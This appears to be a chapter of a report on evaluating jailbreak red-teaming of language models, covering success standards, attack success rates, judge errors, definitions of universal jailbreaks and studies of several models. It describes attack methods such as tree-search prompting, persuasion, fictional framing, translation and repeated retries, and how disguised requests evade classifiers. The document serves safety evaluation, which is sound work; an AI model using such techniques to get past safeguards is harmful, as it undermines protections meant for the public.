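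The red team also needs the same feedback a real attacker would get. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike and running every check even after one has flagged the request, so that neither the wording nor the delay reveals which layer flagged it. Anthropic's notice to Fable 5 users reveals that a classifier has intervened. This may well be justified, because honest customers would otherwise not know that a weaker model had answered them. But a test that hid the notice would make the red team's task harder than a real attacker's.

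### Four standards of success

Suppose a tester asks for working ransomware. The least demanding standard counts the attack as a success if the model does not refuse. An attack would meet this standard even if the model agreed to write malware and then supplied a function for adding two numbers, an example given in *Rethinking How to Evaluate Language Model Jailbreak* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2024).

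A stricter tester asks whether the answer broke the developer's policy. An answer that encouraged the user to extort money from hospitals would break it even if it contained no code. The next standard requires specific, correct help, which in this case means code that encrypts files. The strictest requires that the answer would advance a real attack. To meet it, the code might have to get past the security software on a victim's network, or save the criminals considerable time compared with the tools they already have.

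Each of these standards is harder to judge than the one before. A simple program can detect many refusals, but deciding whether an answer broke the rules requires knowing the policy. Checking whether the help is correct requires running the code or consulting a specialist. The strictest standard also requires a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what the attacker could have done without the model, so two testers can agree that an answer is accurate and still disagree about whether it matters.

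The industry consortium MLCommons uses the second rung in its jailbreak benchmark. It measures the share of a system's answers that comply with the rules, first under ordinary conditions and then under attack:

resilience gap = normal share − share under attack

If 95% of a system's answers normally follow the rules and 75% do so under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points. MLCommons calculates this gap for each type of hazard, which helps developers find where their systems are weakest. But a useless answer that breaks the rules widens the gap as much as one that would help a criminal.

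FAR.AI's leaderboard falls between the second and third rungs. Timm and colleagues use three automated judges, each scoring from 0 to 1. To count as a success, an answer must score at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance to the original goal, and contain at least half of the harmful elements on a list written for that request. A polite refusal followed by detailed instructions can therefore count, while an enthusiastic but general answer does not. A detailed answer to a different harmful question fails on relevance.

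The choice of requests supports this standard. For half the test set, FAR.AI wanted requests that would be harmful whatever the user's stated purpose. A question about getting a gun for a mass shooting would not qualify, because it is an ordinary question once the stated intent is removed. Outside specialists checked whether anyone could make the requests sound innocent without changing their substance. They agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where industrial and malicious work overlap.

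Timm and colleagues do not directly check whether the answers are accurate or how much they would help. They also built the lists of harmful elements from the answers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a jailbroken model whose weights anyone can download, so an answer that matches the list could contain the same mistakes. Even if it is right, it may give the attacker no more than the downloadable model would. This hardly affects a comparison of how well different companies enforce their rules, but it limits what the results can show about added danger.

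The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses a method that comes closer to the top rung. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which models write step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. A judge scores each set out of ten, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. AISI had some of the procedures carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. It also compared people without scientific training who used AI models with a group who had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus were 4.7 times higher in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). These experiments measured what models could do rather than how well their safeguards worked. A red team could use the same approach on answers obtained through a jailbreak, although it would be slow and expensive, and for some weapons nobody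 could responsibly carry out the laboratory check.

Which rung to use depends on the threat model. If the developer is worried about a hostile journalist, one offensive sentence is a failure even if it would help nobody. If the developer is worried about a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, the third rung is the lowest that gives much information about the danger. Reporting results for several rungs is often sensible, since a system that rarely refuses but seldom gives correct help has a different problem from one that usually refuses but is accurate when it fails to refuse.

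People often disagree publicly about jailbreaks because they use different standards of success. When Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny the Liberator had not really jailbroken Fable 5, it was applying one of the stricter standards, which is hard to meet with screenshots of answers.

### Fluent but wrong answers

Testers most often skip the third rung. Language models write confidently whether or not they are right, and a non-specialist judge may accept any detailed answer that stays on the subject. The measured success rate then includes attacks that produced instructions that do not work.

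In 2024 Cai and colleagues proposed replacing the single yes-or-no verdict with three. Safeguard violation records whether the answer contains anything the developer prohibits. Informativeness records whether it gives relevant information about what the attacker wanted. Relative truthfulness records whether the content is true to the attacker's purpose, which presumably allows for requests such as fake news, where the attacker wants a false story.

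Separate verdicts can account for attackers' different motives. Someone who wants to embarrass the company needs only a safeguard violation, while someone who wants to commit a crime also needs useful information. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked for a message spreading fake news and produced a notice headed "fake news alert" that merely apologised for false reports. Cai and colleagues classed this as a violation but not as informative. A test with a single verdict would have to treat it as a complete success or a complete failure.

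Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, go further by checking the content against outside sources. They examined 322 multi-step answers from five jailbreak datasets and found that about 95% of the requests were for instructions rather than facts. Instructions can fail in more ways than a statement of fact can. For example, a procedure may be useless because two steps are in the wrong order, even if every step is correct.

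They therefore require a successful answer to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. Their system, SEAV, splits an answer into steps and searches the web for evidence on each one. It then shuffles the steps, so that the original order doesn't influence the result, and has a language model work out which steps must come before others. The model compares the result with the answer and scores how usable the instructions are from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.25 counts as a success, which is not an especially strict standard.

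Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to answers that earlier benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks. On three of the benchmarks, it rejected 58 of 168 answers, with rejection rates ranging from 22% to 51%. On a fourth, it accepted all 77. Nobody independently established which verdicts were right, so the rejections don't prove that the benchmarks were wrong. Still, a success rate is weak evidence of danger if a reasonable change of definition could reduce it by a fifth or a half.

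Another of their tests used 154 answers from models that gave deliberately wrong help instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods accepted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks. SEAV did better but still accepted 42%, which fell to 18% with a different judge model and search service. StrongREJECT, which McKenzie and colleagues used in their study of layered safeguards, had the highest rate. They counted only answers that received its top score, but some of their 71% may still be convincing but wrong answers.

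Checking validity has its own weaknesses. SEAV can accept vague instructions such as "tighten until secure", which are correct but not much help. In a follow-up check of 553 answers, only about 60% of those in scope had enough specific detail. A web search is also unlikely to confirm anything new, such as an exploit for an unknown flaw, so testers should run code where it is safe. For some requests, the developer wants a refusal however poor the answer would be. If a model attempts a recipe for a chemical weapon and gets the chemistry wrong, SEAV would record a failed attack even though the safeguard failed. Wu and colleagues accept this and present their method as an addition to tests of refusal.

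Jailbreaks can be harmful even though some of the answers they produce are wrong. The benchmarks that SEAV rejected so often date from 2024, when models were much weaker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, with the most time to think, lost 7.7%, and only about 2% under the strongest automated attack.

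These results make the heavy losses that Cunningham and colleagues measured in Claude Opus 4 look less reassuring. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe. But their multiple-choice questions were easier than real misuse in one respect, because the right answer was among the options. The losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and they averaged 40% in a preliminary trial on an agentic task. Losses on a long project may therefore be larger than the headline figure.

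The same study shows why testers must measure evasion and accuracy together. Some elaborate ways of disguising a request got past Anthropic's classifier between 52% and 92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Testers who looked only at the classifier would rank these attacks close to the strongest one, which evaded it at least 92% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%.

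### What "universal" means

A jailbreak that produces one correct and dangerous answer may not work on any other question. Testers therefore want to know how far a technique generalises. They usually reserve the word "universal" for the techniques that worry them most, but they disagree on what it means.

Anthropic's bug bounty defines a universal jailbreak most broadly, as one that reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the question, whereas a narrow jailbreak depends on the details of a particular question or context. In practice, participants try to get answers to a fixed set of harmful biology questions, and Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy. A technique that worked on every hacking request but no biology question would fail. Anthropic publishes no pass mark and decides for itself how much harmful information is enough.

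AISI defines universal jailbreaks as techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. When it reports how long one took to find, it counts a technique that achieves a "high rate" of compliance, again without giving a number. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at AISI, gave a more practical definition in his December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. He described a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, so that the user can carry out a process that takes many exchanges with the model. One toxic remark would not count, even if other people could easily reproduce it.

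Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests, half of them highly technical and half more general but plainly malicious. Reaching 75% takes 54 successes, so a jailbreak has to work on requests of both types. (The methods section gives the threshold as "at least 75%", which matters only for a jailbreak that succeeds on exactly 54.) By this definition, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for two of the four leading models tested in July 2026 with the attacks it tried.

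Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, on the podcast page for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, defends calling a jailbreak "universal" even if it works in only one domain, because different domains correspond to different attackers. A ransomware gang has little use for biology, so a technique that works across all of cybersecurity is universal for its purposes.

A technique can be universal under one definition but not another. One that succeeds on 80% of cyber requests and nothing else is universal under FAR.AI's definition, fails Anthropic's biology test, and probably doesn't meet AISI's written definition, which refers to a range of categories. FAR.AI would not call a technique universal if it succeeded on 60% of requests in all five domains, but AISI might. A report that a tester found "no universal jailbreaks" is therefore hard to interpret without the definition.

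Other people can check FAR.AI's threshold, but it gives every request equal weight. An attacker may be able to look up most of the answers elsewhere and need the model for only a few difficult ones. A technique could therefore score 75% and be of little use because it fails on those few, or score 10% and be dangerous because those are the ones it unlocks. Davies's definition handles this better because it starts from the process the attacker wants to complete, although it is harder to turn into a number.

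### Ten answers in a row

A simple calculation shows how a success rate per question relates to a whole process. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten questions, and the jailbreak gets each one through 75% of the time. With one try per question, the chance of getting all ten is:

0.75^10 ≈ 0.056, or about 6%

Now suppose the attacker can try each question up to three times. A question fails only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.25^3, or about 1.6%. The chance of getting all ten answers becomes:

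(1 − 0.25^3)^10 ≈ 0.854, or about 85%

The same technique looks like a minor nuisance in the first case and a serious breach in the second. A red team that allows only one attempt per question will badly underestimate an attacker who can ask again.

The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of every other, whether at the same question or a different one. This is reasonable if failures come from randomness in how the model chooses its words. It is wrong if a classifier consistently blocks the same quarter of the questions, because three tries at a blocked question are then no better than one. FAR.AI's 75% is a share of different requests, so testers would have to repeat the failed 25% to learn whether they would get through on another attempt.

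Dependence between questions can help the attacker instead. Suppose the jailbreak works for every question in 75% of sessions and for none in the rest. Each question still has a 75% success rate, but the attacker now has a 75% chance of getting all ten answers on the first attempt.

The attacker also has to recognise a failure to know to try again. A refusal is obvious, but a novice may not notice that a fluent answer is wrong. If each answer that gets through is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting ten correct answers with three tries each falls from 85% to about 30%. Anthropic makes a similar point in its draft framework for grading jailbreaks. If a technique produces many outputs and only an expert can pick out the good ones, the attacker still has to supply the expertise that the model was meant to replace.

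Retrying also makes the attacker easier to detect. With up to three tries per question, the attacker would trigger an average of about 3.3 blocks over the ten questions. A developer that reviews accounts after two or three blocks might stop many such attempts, though honest researchers could trigger as many blocks. But the attacker may not need the model for every step. If a textbook supplies three of the ten answers, the chance of success with one try per question rises from 6% to 13%.

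### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

When Anthropic classifies jailbreaks, it considers how much behaviour each one unlocks and how harmful that behaviour is. The classes depend on the safety margin, which is the set of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers deliberately block. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than for any earlier model.

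A minor jailbreak gets a request through the safety margin, or sometimes through the ambiguous area beyond it, without reaching the behaviour that the classifiers are mainly meant to prevent. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only a specific part of that behaviour. Anthropic generally considers these low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do so little with each one. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 at the start of July 2026, it considered all the reported jailbreaks of the model minor.

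In cybersecurity, the safety margin overlaps heavily with what Anthropic calls low-risk dual use. That category includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding software flaws that other models or tools can already find. High-risk dual use includes developing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models would struggle to detect. Anthropic intends to block these activities even though security professionals do them every day. A separate prohibited category covers activities such as writing ransomware, which are much more useful to attackers than to defenders.

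A tester can't always tell from the prompt whether a jailbreak is low-risk or high-risk. The same request to look for flaws in a program could be either, depending on what the model finds and whether other models could find it too. To decide, the tester has to give those models the same program. The classification may change as they improve.

The scheme is useful because it stops testers from treating every bypass of a classifier as a catastrophe. A larger safety margin can make the system safer while increasing the number of reported jailbreaks, because the classifier blocks more harmless requests and getting one through still counts as a jailbreak. But the developer decides where the margin ends, and it has an interest in calling a jailbreak minor. Outsiders can check its judgement only if they see examples of what it puts on each side of the line, such as those Anthropic has published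 for cybersecurity.

A narrow jailbreak can still be serious, since a single behaviour may be all an expert attacker needs. Anthropic's draft framework therefore lets assessors raise the severity of a narrow or unreliable technique if it reveals, for example, a critical and previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

Finally, the margin changes when developers adjust their classifiers. Anthropic has relaxed Fable 5's biology classifiers, so a technique that counted as a minor jailbreak of the original version could now get only answers that the system would give if asked directly. Testers who report how many jailbreaks they found should therefore identify the classifier version and count minor jailbreaks separately.

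## Measuring success rates and knowing when they can be compared

The most common result of a red-team test is an attack success rate (ASR), usually the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 20 used only ASR to evaluate attacks. An ASR depends on how the test was run, much as a poll result depends on whom the pollsters asked and how they worded the question, but people often quote it as if it were a fixed property of a model.

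### What the rate estimates

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the usual definition. For each harmful request in a test set, a judge returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the ASR is the average:

ASR = requests successfully attacked / requests in the test set

When testers make N attempts at each request, a variant called ASR@N counts the request as a success if any of the N attempts works. Some testers divide successful attempts by all attempts instead, which usually gives a lower figure.

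Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the ASR as an estimate of a probability that testers cannot observe directly. For a single attempt, that probability is:

α = Pr[s(M(T(P)), P) = 1], with P drawn from D

As in the formal definition of a jailbreak, M(T(P)) is the model's answer to the rewritten request. D is the whole population of requests the tester cares about, and s returns 1 if the answer really meets the standard for success. In practice, testers approximate D with a list of requests and s with an imperfect judge.

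Before running the test, testers have to fix the set of requests, the attack and its settings, the number of tries, the model's sampling settings, the judge, and the rule for combining several tries into one verdict. Changing any of these can change the attack success rate (ASR) even if the model stays the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A medical trial, for example, should not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measure its own underlying probability. They argue that published comparisons often fail one or both conditions.

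### Repeated tries

An attack with a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100) and a 98% chance in 400, although the attack has not improved.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation, which varies the model's sampling settings, and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. But for each request, they drew eight answers under each of 49 settings for the first attack, then used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. They took only one answer per request for the second. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the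 gap between 89% and 31% does not show which attack is better. A fairer test would have let the second attack use 392 of the 500 strings it produced during its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the first attack on two sizes of Llama 2 with 100 requests, drawing 49 answers to each request under every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under almost all settings. The rate for the best of 49 tries rose with temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests, but they gave others that had almost never succeeded a small chance on each try, and those chances added up over 49 tries.

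Testers can't calculate a many-try success rate from an average single-try rate, because the chance of success can differ between requests. If every request has a 1% chance per try, 400 tries at each will succeed on about 98% of requests. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but 400 tries at each will succeed on only about half of them.

Plain repetition can also rival elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries each, against a baseline that sent the original request once. On Llama 2 7B, the best method scored 88% and many scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each, at a very high temperature and with no jailbreak, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of the requests. The two studies used different judges, so these figures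 are not exactly comparable either. But anyone who proposes a many-try attack should show that it beats sending the original request the same number of times.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed that changing the number of tries can reverse how two attacks rank. They ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of them, and one that wraps it in layers of fiction succeeded on 32%. The rewriting attack had five separate searches and up to 25 answers per request, while the fictional attack had one answer. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds and gave the fictional attack five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fictional attack's rose to 66%.

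With 50 requests, each of these rates has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 percentage points, which is too small to explain the reversal. But the researchers changed both the number of searches and the number of answers for the rewriting attack, so the result does not show which change mattered more.

They also sent the unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at the default temperature of Ollama, a popular program for running models. In the main test, with one try per request, none had succeeded. With 100 tries, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once according to their strictest judge, and about 42% according to an informal reading by hand. A test that sends each request once can therefore miss much of what a persistent user would get, even one who knows no jailbreaks.

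### The attack's own settings

Most automated attacks have adjustable settings, such as how many examples to include in a prompt, and papers tend to report the success rate of the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, call such figures incomplete rather than wrong. They tested an attack that teaches the model an invented code and then makes its request in that code. On Mistral-7B, they tried 36 combinations of settings on 100 requests. The best combination succeeded on 81% of requests and the average across combinations was about 16%, but every request succeeded under at least one combination.

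They propose reporting the gap between best and average as a share of the best:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR = (81 − 15.9) / 81 ≈ 0.80

A high value means that somebody who picked settings at random would do much worse than the published figure. Another recommendation is that papers report the combined coverage of all settings, because an attacker can try more than one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best single combination reached only 17%, but all 36 together reached 43%.

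Combined coverage is a useful warning to defenders, but it is a best-of-36 result, so the judge has 36 chances to make a mistake on each request. If a judge marked 2% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, it would count about half the requests as successes even if every attempt had failed.

### Errors in the requests and the judging

Two tests with the same number of tries can still be misleading if the requests are not harmful. For example, Chu and colleagues' test set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the set's ten requests about political activities, a category in which Chu and colleagues had reported ASRs above 80% on two OpenAI models. They judged that answering one request would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Much of that high ASR may have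 measured the models' willingness to answer reasonable questions.

Errors by the judge are harder to spot. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 1% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 3% of failures. The reported rate is:

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0387, or about 3.9%

This is nearly four times the true rate, and only 0.009 / 0.0387, or about 23%, of the flagged answers are real successes. If the true rate were 50%, the measured rate with the same judge would be 46.5%, and about 97% of the flagged answers would be real successes. A judge that was good enough for the weak models of 2023 can therefore be badly misleading on a well-defended model, where nearly all attempts fail and even a small share of wrongly flagged failures can outnumber the real successes.

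Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, this gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.01, which is the true rate. But when successes are rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If the tester believed that rate was 2% instead of 3%, the corrected success rate would be 2.1%, more than double the true one. The tester would need a large sample of human labels to estimate the false-positive rate precisely enough.

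Repeated tries make a judge's false positives a bigger problem. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of failed tries as successes, then over 100 independent tries it would report at least one success for about 95% of requests where every try failed.

Using the same judge for two systems does not make the comparison fair, because the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, but catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the second. They also cite a real case in which two kinds of judge often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with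 other models.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of judging answers. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier scores how risky the answer seems. The third judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, uses the StrongREJECT benchmark's instructions to assess whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table shows ASRs averaged across the three target models for four of the attacks and for the requests without any attack.

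| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Automated refinement (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Layers of fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under Qwen3-30B. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna answers that the scoring model had selected and found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but merely translated the request back into English. The strong result for persuasion also needs some caution, because Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the answers. Nobody had checked its accuracy as a judge against independent human labels.

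*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports such a check for four other automated judges. People labelled 6,642 answers that four open models gave under five methods of attack, including plain repeated requests. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. One was right on 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. In one comparison, an attack that generates many random variations and keeps the best result had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

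These results probably make the judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test. To save labour, the researchers had people label only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Still, the study shows that automated judges struggle with answers that look harmful at first sight, and those answers determine the ASR in a test of a strong system.

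Xu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about some judges. In their comparison with human labels, a system in which several language models discuss each answer produced an overall ASR within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that is much cheaper to run, was off by 8.33 points, and a simple yes-or-no prompt to a language model was off by 11.66.

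But a small difference in overall ASR does not prove that a judge is accurate, because failed attacks wrongly counted as successes can cancel out successes the judge missed. The multi-model judge's F1 score of 0.99 (where 1 is perfect) is better evidence, because it is based on individual verdicts. It is unclear how that judge would perform on the harder answers in the human-labelled study. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* concludes that no judging strategy clearly matches human judgement best. Testers therefore need to check their judge on answers from the system and attacks they are testing.

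### Security Cube and the limits of an average

Xu and colleagues designed Security Cube, a framework that records several properties of an attack besides its attack success rate (ASR). They ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using requests from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. Averaged over the attacks, the ASR was 16.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61.8% for Qwen3-235B. All ten models are now old, so their ranking matters less than how much the results behind it vary.

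For example, an attack called LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 99% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 and none to o1-mini. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet it managed only 5%, but ReNeLLM, which disguises the request as another task, reached 79.5%. A tester who had tried only LLM-Adaptive would have thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost secure. Xu and colleagues measure how far an attack's success is concentrated in a few models with this index:

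concentration = sum over models of (ASR on that model / total of the ASRs on all models)²

With ten models, the index is 0.10 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16. A multi-turn attack called ActorBreaker had a similar average ASR but scored 0.11, so its average better predicts its success rate on any one model.

The researchers also tested how consistently the attacks worked by generating ten prompts for each of 12 questions and calculating how much the results varied. ReNeLLM had the highest average ASR, at 66.6%, but the worst stability score, at 0.44. LLM-Adaptive had the best stability score, at 0.03.

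The stability score is informative only alongside the ASR, because it is zero both when an attack always works and when it always fails. The published scores for individual questions fit the formula for the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. An attack that makes random changes to the text got a fairly good score of 0.16, probably in part because it usually failed, with an average ASR of only 18.1%.

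Averages can hide as much about defences. Xu and colleagues tested five defences on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and reported the share of previously successful attacks that each one stopped:

defence success rate = (ASR without defence − ASR with defence) / ASR without defence

A safety reminder in the system prompt stopped all of the random-changes attack's successes on Llama but only 1.3% on Mistral. The strongest defence, which checked the model's internal activations, stopped nearly all successes for most attacks, but only 32% of ActorBreaker's on Mistral and 46% on Llama. Xu and colleagues say this kind of defence still needs testing against attacks designed to evade it.

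### When no attack succeeds

A result of zero successes leaves room for a success rate above zero. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^1000. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%

When no trial succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the 95% upper bound on the success rate. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a success. A test of 1,000 trials without a success only shows that the rate is below about 0.3%. That rate would still matter for a large service, because an attacker who made 1,000 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

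The bound assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the population of interest. Repeating ten requests 100 times each gives 1,000 trials but covers only ten requests. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every success. If it catches only 90%, the upper limit rises to about 0.33%.

The calculation applies only to the attacks in the test. In McKenzie and colleagues' study of layered safeguards, the standard attack always failed. More trials of it would have tightened the bound without revealing that an adapted attack could succeed.

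### The automated study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two Anthropic models with far more requests than most academic studies use. The original June 2026 version used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open model with its refusals removed ran the attacks that needed a language model. In the strongest attack, it built a tree of prompts, expanding the promising branches and dropping the others. Franco also tried refining a single prompt in a loop, rewriting the request persuasively, and disguising it with fixed encodings and templates.

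A fast automated scorer first flagged apparent successes. Three language models from different companies then reviewed the flagged answers, and Franco counted an answer as a success if at least two classified it as harmful. Tree search succeeded on 11.51% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.10% to Fable 5. Persuasion reached 3.67% and 0.54%, respectively. The fixed disguises succeeded in 0.18% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, with nearly 47,000 attempts on each model.

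With this many requests, the margin of sampling error for tree search is less than one percentage point. The study is good evidence that Fable 5 produced fewer harmful answers than Opus 4.8 under the same automated attack, and that attacks that respond to refusals succeed much more often than fixed ones. The exact rates are less certain, as a later version of the study shows.

In that version, Franco reports that one of the three original judges had confirmed 99–100% of the answers it saw, so a majority needed only one of the other two to agree. Franco replaced the panel with five judges and required four of them to confirm a success. The tree-search rates fell to about 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5. For tree search and persuasion combined, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 10.39% if one judge's vote was enough and 1.37% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 had a lower rate than Opus 4.8 at every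 threshold. But Fable 5.1, which Franco added in the new version, did slightly better than Opus 4.8 at the loosest thresholds and worse at the stricter ones.

The later version also counts how often the models answered at all. Fable 5 gave a non-empty answer to 56.1% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, and Opus 4.8 to 91.0%. Among the tree-search attempts that got an answer, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.74% and 10.13%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes largely from declining to engage.

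That explanation is helpful, but the advantage is still real. An attacker gains nothing from an empty answer, so a developer worried about misuse should look at the success rate over all attempts. A model that answered nothing would get a perfect score, so the developer should also measure how often the model declines harmless requests.

Success rates vary by field, so the overall rates do not describe the danger in any one of them. In cybersecurity, tree search succeeded on 11.4% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.4% of those to Fable 5 in the original version. In child safety, the rates were 27.6% and 13.7%. About a fifth of the requests belong to a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice, and a success there counts as much toward the overall rate as working malware.

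Franco reached the models through a hosted gateway and did not simulate the safeguards of a complete product, such as output filters and monitoring. People did not check the answers on a large scale, and the judges decided whether an answer was harmful, not whether it was correct or gave an attacker anything new. But the panel saw only answers the first scorer had flagged, so the study may have missed some successes.

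Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The results show that automated attacks can find failures in every category, but "reliably" seems too strong for a method that failed on about 94% of requests to Fable 5. If a criminal has one particular goal, their request could easily be among that 94%. The study also did not test whether any single technique worked across a whole domain.

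### What the rate is good for

The ASR is still useful despite these problems. It is cheap to measure because software can run the attacks and judge the answers, and other people can repeat the test if the testers publish their protocol. A developer that wants to know whether a change to a classifier made attacks more likely to succeed needs a result quickly, and could not pay specialists to read thousands of answers after every change.

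The rate works best for tracking one system under one fixed protocol, because many errors then stay roughly constant. If the judge's error rates do not change, the reported difference between two versions is:

reported difference = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true difference

With the judge from the earlier example, a fall in the true rate from 10% to 5% would appear as a fall from 11.7% to about 7.4%. Both measured rates are too high, but the change is in the right direction and 87% of its true size. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on its own cyber jailbreak tests is a reasonable comparison of this kind.

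The protocol has to stay fixed for success rates to be comparable. Franco found that persuasion succeeded on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63% of requests to Fable 5.1, but used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 and regards the size of the increase as uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the increase came from the change of attacker. A new target model may also write in a style that the judge scores differently, so testers need to recheck the judge against human labels when the target model changes.

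Developers may also train on a fixed test's requests, deliberately or by accident, which can lower the ASR without a matching gain in security. Xu and colleagues ran two additional experiments to check whether such training explained newer models' better results on HarmBench, which dates from early 2024, and concluded that it did not explain them on its own. Developers can guard against this problem by keeping some requests private and adding new attacks as a separate series, so that the old series remains comparable.

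Many red-team exercises do not need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to tests that look for examples of what can go wrong. If a tester finds one way to get working help with a dangerous weapon, the developer has a problem to fix whether the technique works 2% of the time or 60%.

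## Measuring the effort an attacker needs

A red team that finds no jailbreak has shown only that its own attempts failed. Two people failing after an afternoon of trying prompts from a public forum is weak evidence that a criminal group with three months would also fail. If specialists who knew how the defence worked spent months on it and failed, most attackers would probably fail too. Testers therefore need to report their effort in a unit that readers can compare with the effort available to the attacker in the threat model.

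Measuring effort also distinguishes systems that a yes-or-no test would rate the same. Davies said in December 2025 that AISI's team had jailbroken every model it had tested. If every model can eventually be jailbroken, the useful question is whether doing so takes more effort than the attacker can put in.

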